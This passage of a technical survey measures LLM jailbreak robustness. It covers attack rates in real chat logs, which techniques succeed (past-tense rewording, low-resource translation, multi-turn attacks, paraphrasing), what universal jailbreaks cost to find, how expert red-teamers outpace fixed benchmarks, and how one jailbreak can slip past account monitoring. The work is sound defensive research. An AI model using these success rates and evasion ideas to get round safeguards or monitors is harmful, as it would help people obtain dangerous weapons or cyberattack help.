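Chat logs come closer to measuring the attackers' share. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labelled opening prompts from a public demonstration of Vicuna. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations with 25 models from a free website, and ran OpenAI's automatic moderation tool on every message. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) pooled these conversations with WildChat and four smaller collections, two of them from hacking events.

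| Source | Period | Sample | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Mar–Apr 2023 | 10,166 opening prompts | Jailbreaks, as labelled by the researchers | 1.75% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Apr–Aug 2023 | 1,000,000 conversations | Any message flagged by the moderation tool | 5.4% |
| *WildTeaming at Scale* | Apr–Aug 2023 | The same conversations | Flagged single exchanges whose prompt drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model | 0.8% |
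| Zhao and colleagues | Apr 2023–Apr 2024 | 2.6 million exchanges | User messages that either of two detectors rated toxic | 10.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Apr 2023–Apr 2024 | 204,736 internet addresses | Addresses that used one of seven well-known jailbreaks | At most 0.6% |
| Creo and colleagues | Mostly 2023–24 | 2.2 million conversations | Conversations with a toxic user message | 5.0% |

These figures are dated, and they vary mainly because they count different things. A message can be toxic without being a jailbreak. Of the user messages that the moderation tool flagged in WildChat, it classed 89% as sexual, so we can learn little from the table about people who want nerve-agent instructions. Jailbreaks also don't always look toxic, and OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 10.5% of them in the human-labelled part of the ToxicChat test set.

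Lin and colleagues' figure is the closest to a true jailbreak rate, but it is based on fewer than 200 jailbreaks from two weeks of a demo that attracted curious early users. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) points out that the LMSYS conversations are also evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models, and that adversarial and explicit prompts cluster early in them.

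If the running example had this 1.75% rate, attackers would send 17,500 of the day's million prompts instead of 100. The developer could then keep its promise of fewer than 100 unsafe answers only if less than about 0.5% of the attacks worked. With 100 attacks, it could keep the promise even if almost 90% of them worked.

The attackers' share also differs between models. In the LMSYS data, 2.3% of conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo contained a flagged user message, compared with 23% for Vicuna-33B. Vicuna-33B gave flagged answers in 6,721 conversations, nearly as many as the 7,083 with flagged user messages. For Llama-2-13B-chat, the counts were 53 and 831. People may have favored the models on which their attempts worked, although Zheng and colleagues also suspect that scripts submitted some of the prompts in bulk.

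Similarly, in WildChat, the five well-known jailbreaks that succeeded more than 60% of the time appeared 6 to 18 times per address that used them, compared with 4 to 5 times for the two less successful ones. Seven prompts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is consistent with attackers repeating what works. If so, the prompt distribution depends on the model's weaknesses, and a developer cannot assume that the attackers' share will stay the same from one release to the next.

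### Traffic that outsiders cannot see

The companies with the most traffic seldom share it. Zheng and colleagues write that commercial providers often hold back their logs for competitive reasons, and Lin and colleagues had no access to data from ChatGPT or its rivals. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) say in *JailbreaksOverTime* that provider traffic would give the most accurate test of a jailbreak detector, but that privacy restrictions prevent its use. They built a substitute from harmless WildChat prompts and forum jailbreaks weighted by users' votes.

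The two largest public logs come from free services that required no account, and they end in August 2023 and April 2024, so they cannot show how people attack the models of late 2026 or what attackers do through paid accounts and APIs. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 come from much more recent traffic, but the rates described earlier measure how often the model gave unsafe answers, not how often people tried to get them.

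Better access would solve only part of the problem. A provider can count only the attacks it recognises, and the most skilful attackers try hardest to look like ordinary users. Any measured share of attacks may therefore be too low, which is the error that matters most for safety.

### Strange strings and plain rewordings

Creo and colleagues compared real attacks with ordinary messages in a sample of about 104,000 conversations, using 12 measures that included likelihood under a small language model, vocabulary and length. The differences were mostly negligible. The largest was in length. A message from a successful jailbreak was longer than a normal one about 60% of the time. They conclude that users can't get past a certain level of complexity, which would help defenders.

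The evidence for this is weaker than the sample size suggests, because Creo and colleagues counted every conversation with a toxic user message as a jailbreak, regardless of intent. Their count therefore includes insults but misses politely worded tricks. The result shows that rude and explicit messages are written much like other messages, but it cannot show how skilled attackers write.

Skilled attackers sometimes move far from ordinary text. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of them disguised the text with a cipher. The researchers chose the set to cover many techniques, so it doesn't show how common ciphers are. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a red-teaming contest in which participants could use only prompts, not optimisation software. There, 51%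 of the adversarial dialogues relied on impersonation or fiction. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of any family of techniques, 9.4%.

Recent models resist preset obfuscations well. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports about 50,000 such attempts per model, of which 0.17% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. Attacks that adapted to the model's answers succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts. Moving a prompt far from ordinary text evidently does little by itself to help an attacker.

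Small changes to a prompt, however, can make an attack much more likely to succeed. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) reports that direct harmful requests to GPT-4o succeeded 1% of the time. Putting them in the past tense raised this to 57% with one attempt and 88% with up to 20. The reworded requests are grammatical sentences on the same subject, so a perplexity filter would have no basis for blocking them.

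How far translation moves a prompt depends on how distance is measured. Translation can replace every word and leave the meaning intact, so the distance is large if it is based on shared words but should be small in a good multilingual embedding. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) found that translating harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, raised the success rate from under 1% to nearly half. Trying several such languages raised it to about 79%.

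Developers have since closed much of this gap. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven models from the GPT-4o generation on 47 translated requests. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, reaching 17% in isiZulu. In 2023, Deng and colleagues measured 83% for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili, on the larger collection those 47 requests came from.

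Attacks spread over several messages still worked. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 conversations that had already defeated some model, and in English between 53% and 84% of them produced harmful answers. Each message in such a conversation can look harmless, so a distance computed message by message may be very small. Translation quality also correlated with attack success, at 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the measure of quality. This result is rough because it covers only four translated languages, but it suggests that unnatural wording made the attacks less effective overall.

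### Model-specific and data-specific prompts

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute the contrast to differences in where weaknesses come from. Let $\tilde q(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ among all possible natural-language prompt-answer pairs with harmful answers, and let $\tilde p_\theta(x)$ be the corresponding probability according to a model with weights $\theta$.

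A **data-specific** prompt has a high $\tilde q(x)$, which means that it naturally goes with a harmful answer. Since developers train their models on much the same text, different models should agree about it:

$$\tilde p_{\theta_i}(x)\approx\tilde q(x)\quad\text{for every model } i$$

A **model-specific** prompt exploits a quirk of one model. It rarely goes with harmful answers in natural language, but triggers them in that model and generally not in others:

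$$\tilde q(x)<\tilde p_{\theta_1}(x),\qquad \tilde p_{\theta_1}(x)\gg\tilde p_{\theta_2}(x)$$

Hu and colleagues place past-tense rewording and translation on the data-specific side, and strings from GCG on the model-specific side.

Nobody can compute $\tilde q$, so the evidence is indirect. The researchers produced data-specific candidates with a diffusion language model, which can propose prompts that would plausibly precede a given answer. They developed attacks against the open model Llama3-8B and tried them on five other models. The diffusion model's prompts transferred much more often than those from GCG or from Best-of-N, which makes random changes such as scrambling words and altering capitals. Two of the five targets were hardened versions of Llama3-8B, so the test covers fewer than five independent models.

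Best-of-N fits the scheme awkwardly. It changes prompts without any knowledge of the model, and Hu and colleagues call it "model-unspecific" elsewhere in the paper. But the selection afterwards makes its prompts model-specific, because the few random variants that work on one model tend to fail on others.

The diffusion prompts were also more varied. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two diffusion prompts was 0.178, lower than for GCG or Best-of-N. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Real attackers vary their methods too. *WildTeaming at Scale* extracted about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics from 16,854 logged prompts, an average of about six per prompt, and grouped them into 5,688 clusters.

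Protection against strange strings need not carry over to natural ones. A version of Llama3-8B that other researchers' adversarial training method had hardened gave in to GCG on 4% of harmful requests and to Best-of-N on none, but to the diffusion prompts on 88%. Each request counts as broken if any of roughly a thousand diffusion prompts worked, so 88% is not the success rate of a single attempt. (Hu and colleagues then used such prompts for training, with better results.)

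A "data-specific" prompt can still be atypical of deployment, because the definition refers to natural language in general, while a robust constraint refers to the prompts people send to one product. For example, a question that is natural on an obscure web forum may hardly ever reach a customer-service assistant.

### Drawing a set around ordinary traffic

An ambiguity set should contain the attacks people will plausibly use and be narrow enough that some useful model can satisfy the constraint. Defining the set by textual distance makes it hard to do both.

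An experiment by Shen and colleagues shows that the failure rate can climb steeply. By November 2023, an update had made ChatGPT resistant to many known jailbreaks. The researchers paraphrased a small part of each of the most effective ones.

| Words changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 47.7% |
| 1% | 51.7% |
| 5% | 77.8% |
| 10% | 85.7% |

If distance is the share of words changed, the step from 0 to 5% implies that the constant $L$ in the Wasserstein bound is at least 6, so the bound is at least 6% even at a radius of 0.01. The rewordings that Angell and colleagues tested show that small changes can also have a large effect on requests without any jailbreak.

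A set based on likelihood has the same difficulty. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, counted pairs of neighbouring word fragments in a trillion fragments of text. They used these counts to exclude any prompt containing a stretch of eight fragments that was too improbable, setting the threshold to admit 99.9% of ordinary text. This blocked the existing optimised strings almost completely. When they adapted the attacks to respect the threshold, the strongest one, a random search, still succeeded on 82% of requests on average across ten open models, compared with 89% without the restriction. For Llama3.1-8B, the success rate fell only from 97% to 96%.

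If the ambiguity set contains every distribution over the permitted prompts, the robust constraint applies to each of those prompts individually, and none of these models comes close to meeting it. This set excludes the unadapted strings and probably many ciphers, but an attacker can still send them unless the developer blocks every prompt outside the set. Blocking can also reject ordinary prompts. Rejecting 0.1% of them would affect 1,000 out of a million a day, ten times the number of attacks in the running example.

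The centre of the set matters as much as its radius. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) compares how language models internally process harmful and harmless prompts. Routine requests were easy to separate from harmful ones, but harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as crime or controlled drugs in a story, were much closer to the harmful prompts. Attacks are therefore closer to the usual prompts of a crime novelist's assistant than to those of a recipe service, and a radius that suits one product may not suit the other.

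A developer can avoid a single radius by listing the distributions that matter, such as ordinary prompts, forum jailbreaks, plain rewordings and optimised strings, and setting a limit for each:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A_k}[\,p(x)\,]\le d_k,\qquad k=1,\dots,K$$

If all the limits equal $d$, the constraint also holds for every mixture of the listed distributions, because a mixture's failure rate is a weighted average of the individual failure rates. The developer no longer needs to know what share of prompts comes from attackers. But each distribution needs its own test sample, and supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts per distribution without a failure. The list also covers only attacks that somebody has already collected.

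Such a list goes out of date within months. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on data from one month of 2023 and applied it to the following nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining it weekly on its own judgements, with no new human labels, kept the miss rate at 0.3% while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. This worked because popular, human-written jailbreaks changed gradually. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. For abrupt changes they needed a second method, which extracts the trick from a suspicious prompt and tests whether it gets a model to answer other harmful requests. This method missed more jailbreaks overall but was better at detecting kinds that the training data lacked, including strings from GCG.

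## How much effort does it take to break current safeguards?

Distance between texts is a poor guide to what attackers can do, since changing a few words can be enough to undo a refusal. Another way to measure a shift is by the money, time and skill an attacker needs to get from ordinary prompts to prompts that reliably fail. This gives an ambiguity set of its own. Let $\mathcal{U}_B$ contain every prompt distribution $A$ that an attacker could find with a budget of $B$. The robust constraint is then

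$$\sup_{A\in\mathcal{U}_B}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}[\,p(x)\,]\le d$$

A developer can choose $B$ to suit the attackers it worries about, such as an amateur with $100 or a skilled team with a month. A single reliable, low-effort jailbreak proves that the constraint fails, but if a search finds none, another search still might.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. They assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These blocks can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. The team drew 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. All the attacks were static, meaning they did not change in response to a model's answers.

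The test used 72 requests in each of five domains. Half were technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and half openly stated a harmful aim. The researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half of those were tried on 24 other requests, and those that passed that round were tried on all 72. An attack counted as universal in a domain if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72 requests.

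| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. The expert did not tailor the attacks to any particular model, so a determined attacker could probably do better. But the expert reused the same few effective building blocks, so these figures overstate the number of separate weaknesses.

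An attacker needs only one jailbreak, but has to make sure that it works. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who goes through the attacks in random order, tries each on eight requests, and tests the promising ones on about 100. The expected cost is

$$C=\bar c\,\big[\,8+95\,\bar s\,\big]\cdot\frac{N}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot R$$

Here $\bar c$ is the price of one attempt, $\bar s$ is the average chance that an attack passes the first screening, $N$ is the number of attacks, and $w_v$ is the chance that attack $v$ passes both tests. The fraction $N/\sum_v w_v$ is the average number of attacks the attacker has to try. The factor $R$ is at least 1 and raises the cost if the successful attacks are minor variations on one idea.

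The dollar figures depend heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, its cheapest domain. This appears to be the money spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The formula above puts the same domain at $206, making it the most expensive of the four in which the random search succeeded. The order of the models, however, stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried. All the figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they leave out the work of building it.

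The $14,000 figure depends on how the researchers handle a search that finds no universal jailbreak. The sum in the formula is then zero, which would make the cost infinite, so they replace the sum with 3. The reasoning is the same as for a test of $n$ conversations without a failure, which supports an upper limit of $3/n$ on the failure rate. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks are universal, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average.

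The result is a lower limit on an attacker's average cost, though Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If exactly 3 in 1,000 attacks were universal, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100, for less than a third of the stated cost. The figure also gives little information about the individual models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same limit in biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either.

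The results for biology are also less certain than the rest. The researchers compared their automatic graders with human judgements of 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, including 33% of those in biology. Some universal biology jailbreaks may therefore have gone uncounted. If the misses were spread evenly over all attacks, even a biology jailbreak that always worked would score only 67%, which is below the threshold. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the graders did find ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Another, less worrying explanation for the zeros is that the four providers' systems blocked at least 80% of the biology requests before the model produced any answer, even when no jailbreak was used.

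### What expert attackers find

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got a very different result on some of the same systems. The Decoder reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks was universal against GPT-5.5 in any domain.

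OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in the next model in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol the week after OpenAI published the system card and found none.

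Both results can be right, because Timm and colleagues measured the average success rate of attacks from a certain pool, while the institute looked for any attack that works, which is a worst case. Finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a rate just under 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a pool of 100 million combinations would contain almost 300,000 universal jailbreaks, and the pool doesn't include attacks that adapt to the model.

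The institute's researchers could adjust their attacks after each attempt, and they had information that ordinary users lack. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, see the exact wording of its policies and watch in real time how its filters labelled each message. For their work on biological safeguards, OpenAI also gave them versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and switched off certain protections so that they could examine others separately.

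A criminal with an ordinary account would probably need much longer than the institute did. But six hours of a skilled tester's time usually costs far less than $14,000, so that figure isn't a reliable minimum. A developer can't learn from either figure what a talented attacker without inside access would have to spend, although most safeguards have to stop this kind of attacker.

The institute has also compared models by how long they take to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published in December 2025, Davies (2025) described two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in about 10 minutes with a public attack it already knew, and needed more than seven hours to break the newer one. At the time of the talk, the team had broken every model it had tried.

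The time also depended on what the attacker wanted. For one model, a narrow set of biological requests took about five hours to unlock, while other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. A single figure for the time needed to jailbreak a model can be badly wrong for a particular kind of harm. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted investment by developers, because a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness in a public attack contest. He calls time a rough metric. Testers' methods also improve, so a model that takes seven hours to break with the latest tools may be better defended than one that took seven hours with older tools.

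### Fixed tests and attackers who adjust

Most published success rates come from fixed collections of attacks. These rates can be misleading, as they were for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Ubicloud, a cloud company, tested it on jailbreaks from published benchmarks and scored its resistance at 93.5 out of 100.

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) also found that the model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. They then tried three jailbreaks that each needed little skill.

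| Attacker's time | Success rate across all domains |
|---|---|
| About 15 minutes | 100% |
| About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Someone had already shared the 15-minute jailbreak on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new one without changes. A fixed test would have exposed this weakness if it had included that prompt. The benchmark score was high because of the attacks the benchmark included, and an attacker can use others.

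OpenAI's tests of its own models show how much the choice of attacks matters. To test GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI used other language models to generate a fixed set of attacks against earlier GPT models. The table shows how often each model refused to give unsafe help.

| Kind of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
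| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 77.0% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol does badly here partly because the attacks were aimed at its generation. GPT-6 Astra faced attacks chosen for their effect on other models, so the table overstates the advantage it would have if both were attacked equally hard. OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker model it had not used for training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise its training attacks. The figures also exclude the filters around the released models. FAR.AI's attacks had to get past those filters as well, which helps explain why GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of them despite failing most of these tests.

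A second test used attackers that respond to the model's answers over several turns. With a budget of $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This standard is demanding, since a model that refused 91.5% of attacks would withstand ten in a row only 41% of the time if attacks succeeded independently. Astra again did better than its predecessors, against attackers quite unlike those it had trained with.

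When OpenAI red-teamed Astra together with its safeguards, known cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them no longer led to working exploits, but searches for new techniques still turned up jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI then took steps to block those jailbreaks. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for being broad enough and leaving the model's abilities sufficiently intact.

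For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak at first let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, this fell to 0%. But the final result comes from a fixed test, because OpenAI measured the repaired system against the same attack that had guided the repairs. The UK institute's repeated successes are better evidence of what an attacker could do by changing the approach.

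The red-team study of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 described earlier found a similar gap between preset disguises and attacks that adapted to the models' answers. Even the adaptive attacks succeeded in less than a tenth of attempts. This is consistent with the fact that FAR.AI did not find a jailbreak that works on three quarters of a domain.

The technology company Cisco found much higher success rates using conversations of several messages. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, with a success rate of up to 88%. This rate is hard to compare with FAR.AI's results, because FAR.AI counted only specific, actionable answers, while information about biological weapons ranges from textbook facts to working instructions.

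In a separate report on 15 models, Cisco (2026) suggests publishing success rates for each family of attacks. It also recommends a manual review of any model whose success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points between two test conditions. By that standard, a developer would have to explain a large gap between fixed and adaptive results before relying on the lower figure.

### How much real help the attacker gets

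FAR.AI's graders checked whether an answer was relevant, detailed and actionable, but not whether it was correct. A jailbreak could therefore count as a success even if the instructions it produced would never work.

Earlier research found that jailbreaks often made models less capable, a loss known as the "jailbreak tax". Timm and colleagues point to newer evidence that this loss disappears as models improve. OpenAI's CyberGym test supports this. With the safeguards' blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The evidence is strongest for cyber, where testers can run an exploit to see whether it works. They can't safely try out instructions for a pathogen, so they rely on expert judgement or harmless substitute questions.

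The number of useful answers an attacker gets also matters. OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and a biological attack to need repeated troubleshooting, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past the safeguards than about a universal jailbreak.

Some people evidently ask for such help. Constantin reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade in the summer of 2025, and that biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate". The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, describes how the terrorist group Boko Haram used AI models to troubleshoot explosives and trained its cells to jailbreak the models.

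### Whether anyone notices the search

FAR.AI's estimates cover the price of using the models but not the risk of getting caught, which could matter more to many attackers. About 1 in 16 random attacks was universal against Grok 4.5. At eight test requests per attack, an attacker would send about 130 openly dangerous requests on average before finding a universal one. Against a model at FAR.AI's statistical limit, the average would be more than 2,600.

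That much suspicious traffic gives a provider many chances to react. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that flagged activity can trigger a review of the whole account, including other conversations, after which the company can restrict or ban the account. A jailbreak that takes six hours in a test with cooperative access might take weeks if the attacker had to keep replacing banned accounts.

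How well monitoring works over repeated requests depends on whether the monitor's mistakes are independent. In a deliberately difficult test, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases and 94.8% of biological ones. If its misses were independent, it would miss three cyber cases in a row only 0.7% of the time. But once an attacker has found a universal jailbreak that gets past the monitor, the same jailbreak may hide every later request.

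Detection also does little against people who use somebody else's jailbreak, because they don't have to repeat the first attacker's failed attempts. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the public jailbreak reduced the whole effort to about 15 minutes.

### The cheapest model

An attacker who can choose between several models will care most about the one that is easiest to break. If $C_i$ is the cost of breaking model $i$, and $M$ is the set of models that are capable enough for the task, the attacker's cost is

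$$C=\min_{i\in M} C_i$$

If Grok 4.5 is good enough for the attacker's task, the attacker pays about $58, and raising the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 from $14,000 to $140,000 makes no difference. Better safeguards on one model still protect against people who use only that model, and they matter for tasks that weaker models cannot do. But the cost of breaking a developer's own model doesn't measure how hard it is to get dangerous help.

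The model that is cheapest to break can also change quickly. In August 2026, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its index of resistance to common attacks. In a later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7, a newer model from the developer of Grok 4.5, ranked third. FAR.AI's July prices may therefore be a poor guide to the models the same companies sell a few months later.

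Developers of models with downloadable weights cannot fix the copies that people already have. Struppek and colleagues note that a jailbreak for such a model can therefore remain useful indefinitely. Anyone satisfied with what DeepSeek-V4-Pro can do will have an easy option for as long as copies of it exist. Someone who needs GPT-6 Astra's ability to find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems has to get past its safeguards or wait until a less protected model can do the same.

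## Can a model be trained to be safe under the worst prompt distribution?

Many of the repairs described so far came after somebody had found a jailbreak, but a developer can also prepare for bad prompts during training. Distributionally robust optimization does this by giving more weight to the training examples on which the model does worst. Adversarial training searches for changes to the prompts that make the model fail. Both can make a model more robust, but no experiment with either has shown a language model keeping its rate of harmful answers under a strict limit for every distribution in a set that includes real attacks.

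### A game between the model and the data

Ordinary training minimises the average of a loss $\ell_\theta(x)$, which measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ does on the example $x$. Robust training minimises the worst average in an ambiguity set:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\,\ell_\theta(x)\,]$$

This is a two-player game in which one player adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss and the other, the adversary, shifts probability between examples to raise it.

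In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) play this game on small batches of training data. For each batch, their algorithm computes the loss of each example, finds the worst weights within the radius, and updates the model using those weights instead of equal ones.

For the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, there is a formula for the worst weights. Suppose the adversary pays a price $\lambda>0$ for each nat of divergence, so that it maximises $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q,P)$. Define a distribution that favours examples with a high loss:

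$$Q_\lambda(x)=\frac{P(x)\,e^{\ell(x)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_P[\,e^{\ell/\lambda}\,]}$$

Taking the logarithm of $Q_\lambda/P$ and averaging over any $Q$ gives, after rearrangement,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q,P)=\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P[\,e^{\ell/\lambda}\,]-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q,Q_\lambda)$$

The last divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q=Q_\lambda$, so $Q_\lambda$ is the adversary's best choice at this price. For any $Q$ within the radius, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q,P)$ is at most $\rho$. The average loss under $Q$ is therefore at most $\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The lowest of these bounds is exact:

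$$\sup_{Q:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P[\,e^{\ell/\lambda}\,]\Big\}$$

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) proves the equality for finitely many losses. The right-hand side is the dual of the original problem and replaces a search over all distributions in the set with a search over the single number $\lambda$.

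Suppose four equally common prompts have losses of 0, 1, 2 and 3. At $\lambda=1/\ln 2\approx 1.44$, the factor $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ equals $2^\ell$, so the adversary weights the prompts in the ratio 1:2:4:8. This distribution diverges from the original by about 0.25 nats and has the highest average loss of any distribution within that radius. A larger radius lets the adversary put more weight on the prompt with the highest loss.

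| Prompt | Loss | Original weight | $\rho=0.25$ | $\rho=0.66$ | $\rho=1.39$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 25% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 0% |
| B | 1 | 25% | 13.3% | 4.7% | 0% |
| C | 2 | 25% | 26.7% | 18.8% | 0% |
| D | 3 | 25% | 53.3% | 75.3% | 100% |
| Average loss | | 1.50 | 2.27 | 2.68 | 3.00 |

With a limit of 2, this model passes on the original prompts but fails at a radius of 0.25. More than half of the next training update comes from prompt D. If D's loss falls below C's, the adversary moves weight to C. At $\rho=\ln 4\approx 1.39$, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst prompt.

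Other distances lead to different weights. With a total variation distance of 0.2, the adversary moves 20 percentage points of weight from A to D, for an average loss of 2.1. With a chi-square divergence of 0.2, the weights are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the average is 2.0. As long as no weight would become negative, the chi-square average equals the original average plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation, so it takes little compute.

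### Training for the worst group

If the developer can sort the data into labelled groups with distributions $A_1,\dots,A_K$, training can minimise the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{k}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A_k}[\,\ell_\theta(x)\,]$$

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* reports that Ramesh and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2024. They computed a separate loss for each group's preference data and trained the model under the worst weighting of those losses. For safety, the groups could be those suggested earlier for separate limits, such as ordinary prompts, forum jailbreaks and plain rewordings.

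With a group adversary, small groups count as much as large ones. If jailbreaks make up 1 in 10,000 training prompts, a KL adversary needs a radius of $\ln 10{,}000\approx 9.2$ nats to put all its weight on them. That radius also lets it put all its weight on any other equally rare set of prompts. The group adversary can put all its weight on the jailbreaks without being allowed these other distributions.

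But somebody has to label the groups, and the loss is still an average within each one. A model that resists 99% of forum jailbreaks can have a low loss for that group even if it fails badly on the remaining 1%.

### Robust training of language models

Mandal and colleagues want a language model to keep working well when its prompts change. They apply total variation sets to both stages of RLHF and to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference data without a separate reward model.

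*Robust LLM Alignment* mainly addresses changes in people's preferences and introduces two variants of DPO. KLDPO gives each training comparison a weight that grows exponentially with its loss, as in the four-prompt example. WDPO uses a Wasserstein set, which it approximates by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty is large when small changes to a training example would change its loss sharply.

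*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* works with rewards. It builds on REBEL, a method that compares two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt and minimises

$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2|x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2$$

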